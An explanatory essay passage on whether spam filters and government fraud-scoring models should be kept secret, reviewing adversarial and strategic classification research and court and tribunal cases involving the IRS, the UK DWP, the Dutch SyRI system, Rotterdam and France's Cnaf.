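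The secret here is one person's vocabulary, so learning it helps a spammer reach only that person. A spammer can infer part of it from the person's public posts, as John Graham-Cumming did with his own address. A vocabulary also can't be replaced the way a key can. If spammers had discovered "Lisp", Paul Graham could have retrained his filter to ignore the word, but then it would no longer have helped his friends' emails get through.

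Personal filters can be accurate. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. But someone has to label the mail used to train them, and Graham feared in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that a popular filter might require too much effort from its users. Perhaps 15 people in a million responded to spam, and if those people didn't train their filters, spam would still be profitable. New users could start with a shared filter, but spammers could then study it.

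*Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, a reply to Graham's essay, predicted that spammers would train their own Bayesian filters and write messages that got past everyone else's, and that the filters would stop working within a year of becoming widespread. Graham and his critic both imagined future spam as a short, friendly note with a link. Graham thought such a bland message would sell very little, while his critic thought it would make spam impossible to tell from real mail. The filter Graham used was still working in August 2003, but Bayesian filters had only recently become common, and an expert's mailbox is a poor test of how well they worked for everyone else.

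### Random choices and false answers

An operator can also try to make the filter unpredictable. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) first show why a single fixed filter is hard to hide. They prove that if an operator can efficiently learn a type of filter from labelled messages, an attacker can efficiently copy it. The attacker collects enough of the filter's verdicts and uses them as labels to train the copy with the same method. The copy will agree with the filter on nearly all ordinary mail, but that doesn't necessarily give the attacker a way to get a particular message through.

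An operator could instead keep two filters and choose between them at random for each message. Suppose they disagree on a share $\Delta$ of messages, and the operator uses the first with probability $p$. Even with unlimited data, the attacker's best copy will then be wrong about the operator's verdict with probability

$$\Delta \min(p,\,1-p)$$

The attacker's copy is wrong most often when the operator chooses between two filters by tossing a fair coin. For example, suppose one filter makes mistakes on 2% of messages, the other on 6%, and they disagree on 6%. The coin toss makes the attacker's copy wrong about the operator's decision 3% of the time. It also doubles the operator's own error rate, from 2% with the better filter alone to an average of 4%.

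Two filters that differed more would confuse the attacker more. But the share of messages on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates, so two accurate filters must be similar. Vorobeychik and Li saw this in an experiment with email from the energy company Enron, in which each of two filters used half the features. Choosing randomly between them made the filters harder to copy when they had little training data, but the advantage faded as they had more data and became more accurate.

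Choosing between two filters at random sacrifices some accuracy, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the attacker. In Vorobeychik and Li's model of a targeted attack, the attacker designs a message to beat one of the filters, and the operator should always choose between them by tossing a fair coin. In the example, this lowers the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 97%. Against indiscriminate attacks, which Vorobeychik and Li say spam tends to resemble, the operator usually does best to use the more accurate filter every time. The coin toss doesn't protect against an attacker who finds a message that passes both filters.

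Giving false verdicts at a fixed rate works even less well, because the errors have no connection with the word the spammer is testing and average out when the spammer repeats the test. If a share $\eta$ of verdicts is false, and each error is independent, the majority of $n$ tests is wrong with a probability of at most

$$e^{-2n\left(\frac{1}{2}-\eta\right)^2}$$

If 10% of verdicts are false, 22 repetitions are enough to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to one in a thousand, compared with 346 if 40% are false. The spammer can therefore still learn everything by sending more queries, while the operator has to misclassify 40% of all mail to make those 346 repetitions necessary. The operator could give the same false answer whenever an identical message arrived, but the spammer could get round this by changing the message slightly each time.

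### Detectors with a key

The closest approach to Kerckhoffs's principle comes from network security. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) built a detector that divides each request to a web server into "words" and calculates what share of them did not appear in earlier requests. Attacks tend to contain many such words. The set of characters at which the detector divides the text can serve as a secret key. Dividing "shop/login" at the slash gives "shop" and "login", while dividing it at the letter "o" gives "sh", "p/l" and "gin". An attacker who knows the method but not the key can't be sure which words the detector will count as new.

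Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010), in *KIDS*, developed the idea into a "keyed intrusion detection system". They tested a sensible set of characters as the key, then random sets. On a scale from 0 to 100, every message in 15 test attacks scored at least 55 with the sensible set, and the minimums were 55 and 56 with the two random sets they describe. Most normal traffic scored below 10 each time. The random keys therefore reduced accuracy very little, at least in this small test.

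The operator could also replace a leaked key, unlike a spam filter's weights, by picking new characters and retraining on the same stored traffic.

But *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker who gets feedback can recover the key with few queries. A key can have a huge number of possible values and still be easy to find if an attacker can test it piece by piece, which a good cipher prevents. There are about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose 20 characters from the 119 that Mrdovic and Perunicic considered, but if a query can reveal whether one character belongs to the key, 119 queries are enough.

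*Randomized anagram revisited* found a similar weakness in Anagram, a detector that used a secret mask to determine how it processed each packet of network traffic. An attacker could recover the mask by sending chosen inputs for a short period, and could then evade the detector more easily than if it had used no mask. An operator who adds this kind of secret therefore has to replace it before an attacker can send enough queries to find it, or keep the detector's answers from the attacker.

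## When publishing the rule helps the filter's owner

Hiding a rule can hurt its owner even if no attacker works it out. Honest people also try to look acceptable, and if they can't see the rule, they may guess wrong and be rejected. Strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better result, models this as a game. Some of its theorems support publishing the rule, but they rely on assumptions about honest people that often don't hold for spam.

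### A game against a spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game in which only the spammer changes anything. In one version, the spammer gains 20 points when a message gets through and loses 1 point for each added word, so adding more than about 20 words isn't worthwhile. The spammer knows every weight in a naive Bayes filter and adds the fewest words that will get each message past it.

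The owner can work backwards from this behaviour. Against the toy filter, a spammer would turn "pills offer free" into "pills offer free meeting thanks", so the owner should treat the longer message as a likely disguise for the shorter one. Dalvi and colleagues calculate how often spam will take the form $x'$ once spammers have disguised it:

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid \text{spam})$$

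Here $A(x)$ is the message the spammer turns $x$ into. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would turn into $x'$.

They tested this on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer disguised them and all 481 afterwards. The new filter missed 93 of the disguised messages and blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the old filter had blocked two legitimate messages. Spammers in this game rarely send anything undisguised, so a message that looks like plain spam is more likely to be legitimate.

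The result doesn't support publishing the filter, because the spammer never sees the new filter and assumes the owner still uses the old one. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words the spammer had added began to look suspicious, the spammer dropped them, and they soon looked legitimate again.

### Committing to a public threshold

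*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) changed the order of play so that the owner publishes a rule first, and people, including honest ones, then decide whether to change their features to satisfy it. Each person gains 1 from being accepted and loses 1 from being rejected, so nobody will give up 2 or more to pass.

Suppose an online marketplace judges new sellers by one feature, and a higher value looks more trustworthy. Half the sellers are fraudsters, who start at 2, and the other half are honest people, who start at 3. Changing the feature costs a seller 1 per unit.

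| Threshold | Fraudsters | Honest sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Published, 4.1 | would have to pay 2.1, so they stay at 2 and fail | pay 1.1 and pass |
| Hidden, 2.5, nobody reacts | fail | pass without paying |
| Hidden, 2.5, fraudsters find it by trial | pay 0.6 and pass | pass without paying |

The published threshold works because honest sellers can afford to reach it and fraudsters can't, as would be true of any threshold between 4 and 5. It makes every honest seller spend 1.1 just to look different from a fraudster, though. The hidden threshold of 2.5 avoids that expense and is better for everyone except fraudsters, as long as nobody reacts to it. But a fraudster who raises the value by 0.2 at a time will get through on the third attempt, at 2.6.

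Now suppose fraudsters can change the feature for only 0.25 a unit, perhaps by buying fake reviews in bulk. They can afford to reach 10, while honest sellers can afford to reach only 5. Any published threshold that honest sellers can meet will admit the fraudsters too, so a marketplace that publishes its threshold will misjudge at least half of its sellers. A hidden threshold of 2.5 would still separate the two groups until the fraudsters found it.

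Hardt and colleagues prove that an owner can efficiently learn a nearly optimal public rule if the costs of changing features are separable. Roughly, this means that each set of features has a value, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the difference between their values. For example, if a school favours children from homes with many books, a family with 50 books has to buy 50 more to look like a family with 100. The best public rule is then a threshold on this value. For general costs, even getting close to the best public rule is NP-hard.

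The theorem compares the learned rule with the best rule anyone could publish, which may still be poor. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that good performance may sometimes require secrecy. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the estimated costs were inaccurate. The test shows the value of planning for gaming, but it doesn't compare a published filter with a hidden one.

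### The price of opacity

How valuable secrecy looks depends on how people respond to a rule they can't see. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, divided the owner's loss under a published rule by its loss under a hidden one. They assumed that people respond strategically only to the published rule, so their comparison treats secrecy as fully effective and ignores people's attempts to guess the hidden rule.

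Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, assumed instead that people look at what happened to others and estimate the rule. An owner uses a rule $f$ designed to withstand gaming but doesn't publish it, and people respond to their estimate, $\hat f$. The "price of opacity" is the resulting increase in the share of people the owner misjudges:

$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f,\hat f) - \text{err}(f,f)$$

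A tiny error in the estimate can have a large effect. Suppose the marketplace hides its threshold of 4.1 and everyone believes it is 4.0. Both thresholds would reject the sellers' original features of 2 and 3, so the estimate is perfect on those. But the honest sellers all move to 4.0 and fail. The fraudsters stay at 2, because the effort of reaching 4.0 would cancel out everything they gain by passing. The marketplace used to judge everyone correctly and now misjudges half of its sellers. People do no more than they think they need to, so they tend to gather at the estimated threshold, where a small error matters most.

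Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. A person who knows the rule passes whenever passing is worth the effort, while a person who misjudges it may fail even then. The price of opacity rises with each honest person rejected this way and falls with each offender.

The paper's main theorem is that secrecy is certain to increase the error rate if the share of people who lose acceptance because of it is more than twice the published rule's error rate. For example, suppose a published rule misjudges 5% of people, and hiding it causes 12% of people to lose acceptance. The published rule wrongly accepted any offenders in that group, so offenders make up at most 5 of the 12 percentage points. At least 7 points are honest people whom the hidden rule wrongly rejects, so the error rate rises from 5% to at least 7%.

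They also simulated the effect on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, using the site's credit grades to decide who was creditworthy. The simulated applicants could change six features, such as the length of their credit history. Hiding the rule increased the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen only a few, the lender rejected about half of the creditworthy applicants it would have accepted under a published rule. One of these applicants would have been accepted without changing anything, but most of her contacts had been rejected, and she misread the rule and changed her features for the worse.

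Secrecy can also help the owner in this model. Ghalme and colleagues found a population for which the classifier made clearly fewer errors when its rule was secret, however many examples people saw. An owner who can predict people's guesses can also choose a rule to suit those guesses, although they think few owners could make such predictions.

Spam is an even clearer exception. Most people who write to a friend or a colleague don't edit the message to please a filter, so hiding the filter can't make them edit it badly. If only offenders react, only they can lose acceptance, and the price of opacity is zero or negative. Honest applicants to the marketplace and the lender, by contrast, have to do something to pass. So do some email senders, such as a charity whose newsletter keeps landing in spam folders.

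### People who respond to last year's rule

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an owner who changes the rule after making mistakes. People arrive one at a time and know every past rule but not the current one. They respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one that followed it, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

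Compared with publishing each rule, hiding the current one can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

That is 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, although an owner with few rules to choose from can limit the damage.

The extra mistakes come from people who follow an outdated rule. Suppose the marketplace has long accepted sellers who upload a tax certificate and now accepts only those who upload a bank statement. An honest seller could provide either, but knows only the old rules and uploads the certificate. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the new rule takes seven rounds to outweigh the old one, and the marketplace wrongly rejects honest sellers until then.

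The owner may also learn less from each mistake when the rule is secret. People who know they can't pass have no reason to change their features, so the owner sees the true ones. People who are guessing may change theirs anyway, and several kinds of applicant can then look identical. Shao and colleagues show that this can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by the number of true feature sets that lead to the same disguise. The same can happen under a published rule if people with no chance of passing still change their features.

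The theorem assumes that some available rule would make no mistakes if everyone knew it. No such rule exists for the marketplace where fraudsters pay 0.25 a unit. The theorem also assumes that the owner doesn't choose rules at random, and it covers the worst possible order of arrivals rather than a typical one.

More importantly for spam, Shao and colleagues' hidden rules don't stay hidden. Their example is universities that publish past cutoff scores, which is closer to delayed publication than to lasting secrecy, whereas a mail provider doesn't publish last month's weights. And when a spammer follows an outdated rule, the delay helps the provider, just as retraining does.

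*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) finds that an owner who chooses rules at random can also do better by showing people each choice before they respond. The owner's extra mistakes, compared with the best fixed rule, then become a negligible share of all decisions over time. If people know only the probabilities, that share in some cases never shrinks to zero. Against a pure adversary, the owner should instead hide the random choice. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that strategic people aren't complete opponents of the owner, since both sides want a qualified person to pass. The interests of a spammer and a mail provider overlap much less.

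### Publishing to change behaviour

An owner may also publish a rule to encourage people to do something useful. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* models a firm that wants to hire talented people but can't observe talent directly. The firm can judge applicants by their education, which makes anyone more productive, and by another feature that only tends to accompany talent, such as wearing glasses. If the firm keeps its rule secret, applicants know that education matters but never discover the other feature. If it publishes the rule, everyone easily fakes the other feature, so it no longer helps the firm identify talent.

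The firm can gain from publishing even under these assumptions, which seem to favour secrecy. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are talented, and 40 of the talented applicants and 10 of the others wear glasses. The firm pays each worker a wage of 1. A talented worker produces 1.5 and the others produce nothing. A degree adds 0.4 to any worker's output, and it costs a talented applicant 0.5 and the others 1.2.

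Under the secret rule, the firm hires the 50 applicants with glasses. They produce 60 and cost 50 in wages, for a profit of 10. The talented applicants already have an 80% chance of being hired, so they don't pay for a degree. Once the firm publishes the rule, everyone wears glasses, and talented applicants need a degree to stand out. The others don't get one, because it would cost them 1.2 and the wage is only 1. The firm hires 50 talented graduates, each of whom produces 1.9, and its profit rises to 45. The talented applicants' expected gain falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

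According to the paper's theorem, publishing the rule helps the firm only if it changes who invests in education. If a degree cost talented applicants 1.1, nobody would get one, and publishing the rule would reduce the firm's profit from 10 to zero. If publication leads everyone to get a degree, the firm can no longer tell applicants apart and gains only if education raises output enough.

Filters rarely use a feature that, like education, can improve the person who acquires it. A spammer who adds "meeting" to an advertisement is still a spammer, and a fraudster who waits a month before using a stolen card hasn't become a better customer. But a public requirement may still separate honest users from dishonest ones, as it can in the model. An identity check might take an honest seller ten minutes but force a fraudster to obtain a new stolen identity for every account. A marketplace could announce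 that requirement and hide the rest of its filter. The model leaves out this option because its firm publishes either everything or nothing.

### Revealing part of the rule

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies owners who can reveal part of the truth about their rule but can't lie. People start with beliefs about which rule the owner might be using, and the owner can rule out some of the possibilities. People then make whatever change best balances their chance of passing against the effort or expense involved.

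One of their results covers people who think every threshold in some range is equally likely. For example, suppose honest people have values of 1 or more, passing adds 1 to a person's utility, and each unit of change subtracts 1. The real threshold is 1.5, and people believe it could be anywhere from 1 to 2.2.

| What the owner reveals | How people respond | Who the owner misjudges |
|---|---|---|
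| The threshold is 1.5 | everyone between 0.5 and 1.5 moves up to 1.5 | offenders between 0.5 and 1, who pass |
| Nothing | nobody moves, because the better chance isn't worth the cost | honest people between 1 and 1.5, who fail |
| The threshold is between 1.4 and 2 | everyone between 1 and 2 moves up to 2 | nobody |

The vague announcement works because being sure of passing takes too large a change. An offender at 0.9 would have to move up by 1.1, to 2, and a smaller move offers too poor a chance of passing. But an offender who can experiment will soon find that 1.5 is enough and move up by only 0.6. The owner then has the same problem as if it had published the threshold, while honest people who believed the announcement still move all the way to 2.

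In another of their examples, the best published threshold classifies only 55% of people correctly. An owner who leaves people 90% sure of a lower, false threshold classifies everyone correctly, because unqualified people aim for the false threshold and fall short of the real one. That advantage would also disappear once a few of them had failed and told the others.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for people judged by a single score. If the owner's threshold is at least as strict as the true standard, revealing nothing lets through no more unqualified people than publishing the rule does, and publishing the rule leads to no more rejections of qualified people than any other truthful announcement would. The second finding gives a mail provider little reason to publish, even if it worries most about losing legitimate mail, because the benefit comes from qualified people adjusting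 to the rule, which ordinary correspondents don't do.

The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs, but a fraud gang can try hundreds of accounts and share what it learns, while an honest seller may apply only once. Suppose the marketplace hides a threshold of 3.9, and fraudsters again pay 1 a unit. The gang finds the threshold by trial, and each fraudster pays 1.9 and passes. An honest seller who guesses 3.8 pays 0.8 and fails. Publishing 3.9 would let the honest seller in, though the fraudsters would still pass. Publishing 4.1 would let the honest seller in and keep the fraudsters out.

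If the hidden threshold were 2.5, the honest seller would pass without knowing it, and publishing it would help only the fraudsters. The same is true of most personal email. For newsletters, a mail provider could publish the steps a legitimate sender must take, such as signing its mail and removing people who unsubscribe, but keep the weights of individual words secret.

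## Secret fraud models in tax and welfare agencies

Tax and welfare agencies use classifiers to choose whom to investigate, and they hide many of them for the same reason a mail provider hides its filter. But unlike a seller who fails one marketplace's checks, a taxpayer or benefit claimant can't go to a different agency. Critics therefore argue, as few do about spam filters, that people are entitled to know how the state judges them, even if publishing the model lets some fraud through. Courts and regulators in several countries have had to decide how far that entitlement goes.

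### The American formula for choosing tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns with a formula called the Discriminant Function, or DIF. A high score means an examination would probably change the tax due. According to an IRS (2006) manual, staff screen the returns that score above a cutoff.

The IRS's case for secrecy is that publishing its formula would help people evade it. Suppose the formula flags anyone who deducts more than 10% of their income as gifts to charity. If the IRS published this rule, people who gave nothing could claim 9.9% without triggering it, and examiners would spend their time on people who really gave more than 10%. A taxpayer also files only one return a year and may never learn why the IRS did or didn't examine it, so working out a hidden formula by trial and error is much slower than with a spam filter. A firm that prepares thousands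 of returns could learn faster.

The IRS built the formula from surveys of how well taxpayers comply with the law. Susan and Philip Long asked for the survey data under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 1979 an appeals court ruled that the IRS had to release the data tapes as long as this didn't risk identifying taxpayers. The IRS feared that people could use the data to work out the formula, just as anyone with a naive Bayes filter's training data could recompute its weights.

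In 1981 Congress added a clause to the law specifically to stop the Longs. It was still in the U.S. Code in February 2026, as part of 26 USC 6103(b)(2). Under the clause, no law can require disclosure of the standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement" of taxes. A House committee explained that the need to keep such data confidential outweighed any legitimate public interest in seeing it. IRS lawyers have advised that the clause also covers an individual return's DIF score, according to Ezel's *DIF examination score could be withheld under section 6103*.

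In *Long v. IRS* (1984), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that under the clause, the IRS has to prove that disclosure would do harm, and a judge must examine that claim afresh. The judge should give weight to the agency's expertise, and can read documents in private or hear the government without the other side present. The IRS hadn't explained in its sworn statement why releasing the tapes would endanger the formula, so the court sent the dispute back for a proper review.

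Government auditors can also examine how well the DIF formula works without publishing it. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) looked at 1,142 examined returns that reported combined losses of at least $100,000. The examinations produced an average of $53,183 in additional tax, and TIGTA found evidence that returns of this type were more productive than those DIF selected. Yet the division concerned used DIF to select most of its returns. The finding shows that a secret model can be a poor choice for part of its job without the public being able to tell, though it doesn't show that secrecy made the formula worse.

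### What the British government withholds

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits and pensions to more than 20 million people. It estimated that it lost £8.3 billion to fraud and error in the year to 2023, and attributed 76% of that to fraud. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt asked the DWP for its data protection assessments of any profiling, machine learning or AI in its counter-fraud intelligence service. The DWP refused because these documents describe what data and techniques it uses and how it interprets its models. It released redacted versions in 2023 and more during a hearing in 2024.

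Hurfurt lost his appeal over the rest on 3 March 2026, in the First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*. The tribunal accepted as "a common sense conclusion" that criminals would change their behaviour if they knew which benefits or activities the DWP was watching. It also accepted that criminals could combine details that look harmless on their own, although the DWP kept no register of what it had already released.

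The public evidence for these dangers was thin. The DWP described two organised frauds. In one, seven people had made claims with stolen identities. In the other, five people had made false claims worth £53.9 million using fake documents, and whenever the DWP rejected a claim, they tried again until it accepted one. Secrecy alone doesn't prevent such repeated attempts. The tribunal noted that nobody had suggested either group used inside knowledge of the DWP's data processing. The panel asked a DWP witness for cases where criminals had exploited information from the department. She knew that criminals exchanged information, but not whether it included anything about the DWP's systems that wasn't already public. The panel also heard evidence in private, which may have been stronger.

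The camera comparison is a better argument for hiding where the DWP is looking than for hiding how a model weighs a claim. A thief can easily walk to another street, but a claimant may not be able to change what the model measures. The tribunal didn't have to settle this, because most of the withheld text wasn't about AI or bias. The tribunal criticised the DWP's public privacy notice as inadequate, but pointed out that the Information Commissioner and the National Audit Office could check the department's conduct.

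The regulator has usually accepted such refusals. In a case about fraud models for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, the DWP disclosed some information and withheld the rest to protect crime prevention, according to the ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024). The following year, the regulator rejected the DWP's attempt to withhold information about its AI tools because the department planned to publish that information later (ICO's *Decision notice* (2025)). In July 2026 it allowed the DWP to withhold guidance on fraud investigations, though that dispute wasn't about a model (ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2026)). A University of Edinburgh study of 51 information requests found the department's disclosures inconsistent, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*.

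The DWP uses a model to flag risky requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for Universal Credit. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff rejected. As a rough estimate, if publication made the model useless, the DWP would lose less than £1.7 million a year in direct savings. The loss could be larger if fraudsters also learned to evade the department's other controls, which it says prevent much more fraud.

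### The Dutch ruling against SyRI

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud by linking files from different agencies, which could include 17 categories of personal data. The system gave points for each sign of possible fraud, with more points for less likely signs, and marked anyone above a cutoff as a potential hit. After a further check, the labour inspectorate could issue a risk report and keep it for up to two years. The law didn't require anyone to tell the person concerned.

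When civil rights groups sued over SyRI, the government refused to show the model even to the judges, arguing that citizens could then adjust their conduct. It described the model as a simple decision tree, but The Hague District Court (2020) said it could not check this. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that agencies could use risk profiles to fight it, but it objected that secrecy made other protections impossible. People who didn't know what had counted against them could hardly defend themselves, and nobody outside could check whether the model treated poor people or immigrants unfairly. That risk was more serious because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court also objected to the amount of data involved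 and the lack of independent review before each project.

The judgment doesn't require agencies to publish their models. The court wrote that the law fell short without insight into the model, "or at least without further legal safeguards to compensate". An agency could therefore argue that strict outside supervision makes up for secrecy. The court didn't estimate how much fraud publication would cause. The government never had to publish the model. It didn't appeal, so the ruling is final, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

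Rotterdam had stopped using SyRI in 2019, but it had its own model for deciding which welfare recipients to investigate. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED used freedom of information requests to obtain the code and eventually the trained model, which used 315 features. They published their analysis in 2023, two years after the city had suspended the model. With a working copy, they could change one characteristic of an invented person and see how the score changed, as an attacker with a copy of a spam filter would. They found that being a woman, a parent, young or not fluent in Dutch could raise a person's score. The code alone wouldn't have revealed this, since it didn't contain what the model had learned from the city's past investigations. Because the model was no longer in use, the test couldn't show whether claimants would have exploited it.

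### France publishes its scoring code

France offers the best chance of finding out, because its family benefits agency, Cnaf, has published a model it still uses. Local offices, which pay 13.8 million households, use the model to help choose which claims to check.

The campaign group La Quadrature du Net had sought Cnaf's code for years. In November 2023 it published a critical report based on versions Cnaf no longer used, and in October 2024 it sued with other groups. Cnaf released the code of its new model on 15 January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Five days later Cnaf was still defending secrecy in court, as the claimants noted in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026). They had also asked for the previous model, which was in use when they sued, but had received no answer when they filed that brief. The old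 model probably couldn't help a fraudster once its successor was public. The claimants expected the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to hear the case in spring 2026.

Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) lists every feature with its effect. The model is a logistic regression that estimates the chance that a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months. Each feature has an odds ratio, which multiplies the odds of such an overpayment:

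$$\text{odds} = \text{baseline odds} \times \prod_i \text{OR}_i$$

Suppose a household's other features give it a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Having a child over 19 multiplies the odds by 2.1, which raises the chance to 19%. If someone in the household has also repeatedly made large downward corrections to the income on its forms, that multiplies the odds by another 2.9 and raises the chance to 40%.

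The model's publication in January has already changed the legal argument, because both sides can now cite numbers from the model in use. The claimants can point to particular features that raise a household's score and argue that these discriminate against protected groups. Cnaf can reply that it left out nationality, sex and address, and that features such as income are unavoidable when income determines the benefit.

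Nobody in these disputes appears to have published a measurement of evasion before and after disclosure, and even Cnaf's figures may not show whether disclosure had an effect. The agency plans to track how often the model's checks find overpayments, and to compare the results with random selection and with picking the households that receive the most money. But it published the model in the same month that it began using it, so there is no period of secret use for comparison. Cnaf will also keep the model unchanged for several years. That gives people plenty of time to exploit it, but the model may also get worse because benefit rules change.

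### Which features a claimant can change

In their argument, the agencies assume that people who know the model can change what it measures. The French list allows this assumption to be tested one feature at a time. The odds ratios below are from the version of the model for the period since Cnaf began filling in claimants' income from employers' data.

| Feature | Effect on the odds | Could a claimant change it? |
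|---|---|---|
| A child over 19 in the household | × 2.1 | not the age, though a claimant could hide the child |
| High total benefits | × 2.9 | only by claiming less |
| A guardian manages the claim | × 0.3 | hardly ever |
| Declared self-employment | × 1.8 | yes, by not declaring it |
| Repeated large downward corrections to pre-filled income | × 2.9 | yes, by making fewer or smaller ones |

Knowing the first three would help a fraudster little. Someone who claims less to avoid attention also costs the agency less. Publication would give a dishonest claimant a reason to hide self-employment, since hiding it would lower the score, but that claimant already has a reason to hide earnings because declaring them can reduce the benefit.

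The corrections are the clearest case for secrecy. A claimant who knew the limit could understate their income by slightly less than that amount, just as a Stack Overflow cheat could stop at nine votes. The limit would still restrict how much they could gain. They would also have fairly little opportunity to do this, since Cnaf says claimants now accept 96% of the pre-filled forms without asking for changes.

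For ethical reasons, Cnaf also excluded some features that claimants could have manipulated much more easily, such as how often they log in or telephone. Leaving them out also makes the model safer to publish.

Many of the people this model flags aren't trying to evade anything. Cnaf describes it as a search for mistakes, and only 7% of the 166,000 checks it prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. A parent who has misunderstood which income to declare might read the odds ratios to find out which parts of the form cause trouble, so publication could prevent some overpayments. But the model also contributed to 26% of the frauds Cnaf's offices detected that year, so deliberate evasion would matter.

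Fraudsters who use stolen or invented identities can choose features, such as age, that a real claimant can't change. A gang with a thousand stolen identities can use the ones that belong to 50-year-olds, and it can also invent a family with no adult children. The DWP's two examples were frauds of this kind, and its witnesses said that organised groups worried them more than individuals did. Hiding a model's use of age therefore protects an agency against identity thieves much more than against ordinary claimants. The case for secrecy is weaker for a model used to assess existing households, whose details the agency can check against employers' records.

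The examples of warning signs in the SyRI law's legislative history also vary in how easy they are to avoid. One was a person renting several garages and registering several vehicles in a short time. Someone could avoid triggering it by using a friend's name. Another was a couple who claim benefits separately but live together. Hiding their shared address would take continuing effort, and they may not know which agency holds traces of it.

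### Between secrecy and publication

An agency can release a model after it stops using it, as Rotterdam did. Researchers can then test it for bias, and what fraudsters learn from it helps them only where the new model is similar. Cnaf's old and new models could still have a lot in common, because both are meant to detect the same kind of overpayment and many causes of overpayment won't have changed. Delay also hurts people who were wrongly flagged. Cnaf's previous model ran from late 2019 until the end of 2025, so someone wrongly flagged at the start would have waited six years to find out why.

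Agencies can also explain individual decisions. *Taxpayers win transparency battle against SARS* (Gibson, September 2026) reports that a South African court ordered the tax authority to disclose its records to a wholesaler, Devland, which was challenging a refusal to let it postpone paying R1.9 billion in tax. Devland had asked for, among other things, the risk assessment that led to its audit. The tax authority argued that disclosure would undermine its audits, but the judge preferred "calibrated solutions over blanket exclusion". The case concerned one company's file, not a scoring model, so it doesn't entitle taxpayers to see how the authority ranks everyone else.

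An agency can also show the model to someone who must keep it confidential. This partly worked in the Hurfurt case. After the Information Commissioner's lawyer questioned a DWP witness in private about the redactions, the department reconsidered overnight and agreed to release more about the risks to people's data. But Hurfurt couldn't see what he was arguing about, and had to rely on inference and general principles. Auditors may also ask different questions from claimants, who want to know why they are being investigated. TIGTA, for example, wanted to know whether the IRS was collecting enough money.

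Random checks avoid much of the problem. An agency can publish the entire method and hide only the next draw, which is a secret it can easily replace, as Kerckhoffs wanted. Members of Cnaf's ethics committee expected the agency to have difficulty avoiding a debate about random selection, according to minutes from Cnaf (2025). Cnaf already checks 6,000 households at random each year to measure errors. In two years of these checks, 18% of households had an overpayment large enough to be one the model is meant to find, so 82% of purely random checks would go to households without one. Random selection would also mean more checks on households with no income, which the model tends not to select because they have less to report incorrectly.

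### What European law requires

EU data protection law gives people extra rights when a fully automated decision significantly affects them, including a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Agencies often argue that these rights don't apply because their models only suggest cases and a person decides. The EU Court of Justice limited that argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, by ruling that a score can itself be the decision if others rely on it heavily.

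One issue in the French case is whether this applies to fraud models. Cnaf argues that calculating a score isn't a decision, and that inspectors consider other information before choosing whom to check. The claimants cite minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, which record that inspectors check nearly all households in the top 1% of scores. The Hague court left the question open for SyRI, although it found that a risk report significantly affected a person even if no penalty followed.

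In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessor had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the assessor claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the assessor's interest in secrecy in that case.

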